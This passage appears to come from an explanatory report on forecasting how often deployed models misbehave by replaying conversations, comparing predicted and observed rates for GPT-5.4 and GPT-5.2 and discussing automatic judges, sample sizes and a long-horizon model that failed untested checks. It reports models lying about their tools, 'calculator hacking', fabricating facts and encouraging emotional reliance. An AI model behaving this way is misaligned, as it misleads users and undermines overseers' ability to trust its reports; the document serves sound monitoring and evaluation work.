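| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer, but the behavior became more than three times as common. In 10 million responses, the predicted rate would produce about 170 cases and the observed rate about 3,500.

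Sampling error can't explain this miss. In 200,000 replayed conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three or four cases, and the 95% upper confidence bound would have been below 5 per 100,000. The observed rate was seven times higher. The replay differed from real use, and a confidence bound doesn't account for that difference. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the responses with different software from what serves users, a problem they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

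Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They were closer to the observed rate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but their average score was slightly worse. The replay was more useful for behaviors that changed more. Its forecast was closer for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer can't know in advance which behaviors will change, but forecasts matter most for those that do.

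In these comparisons, the same automatic judge labeled the responses before and after release, so a kind of failure that it always overlooks wouldn't appear as a forecasting error. Failure rates also changed from week to week while a model was in use, often by more than they changed between one model and the next, so a forecast that is accurate for one week can be wrong for another.

None of the behaviors in the table was extremely rare. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterward, a form of importance sampling.

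Detecting a new kind of misbehavior takes even more data, because nobody has written instructions for the judge to find it. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds of misalignment more common than about 1 in 35,000. For a single kind of failure chosen in advance, finding no cases in the same number of conversations would bound its rate at about 1 in 233,000.

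Forecasts from public data are less accurate. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models. 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use. For six behaviors related to the work of AI agents, such as lying about tools, the average error was about 37 times larger than for the other behaviors. A few very large errors probably account for much of that average. WildChat consists mostly of short, older chats, so it gives a model few chances to show these six behaviors.

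New abilities can make even recent data unrepresentative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and better monitoring. Replaying more short conversations would probably not have revealed these failures, because short conversations gave the model fewer opportunities to take unwanted actions.
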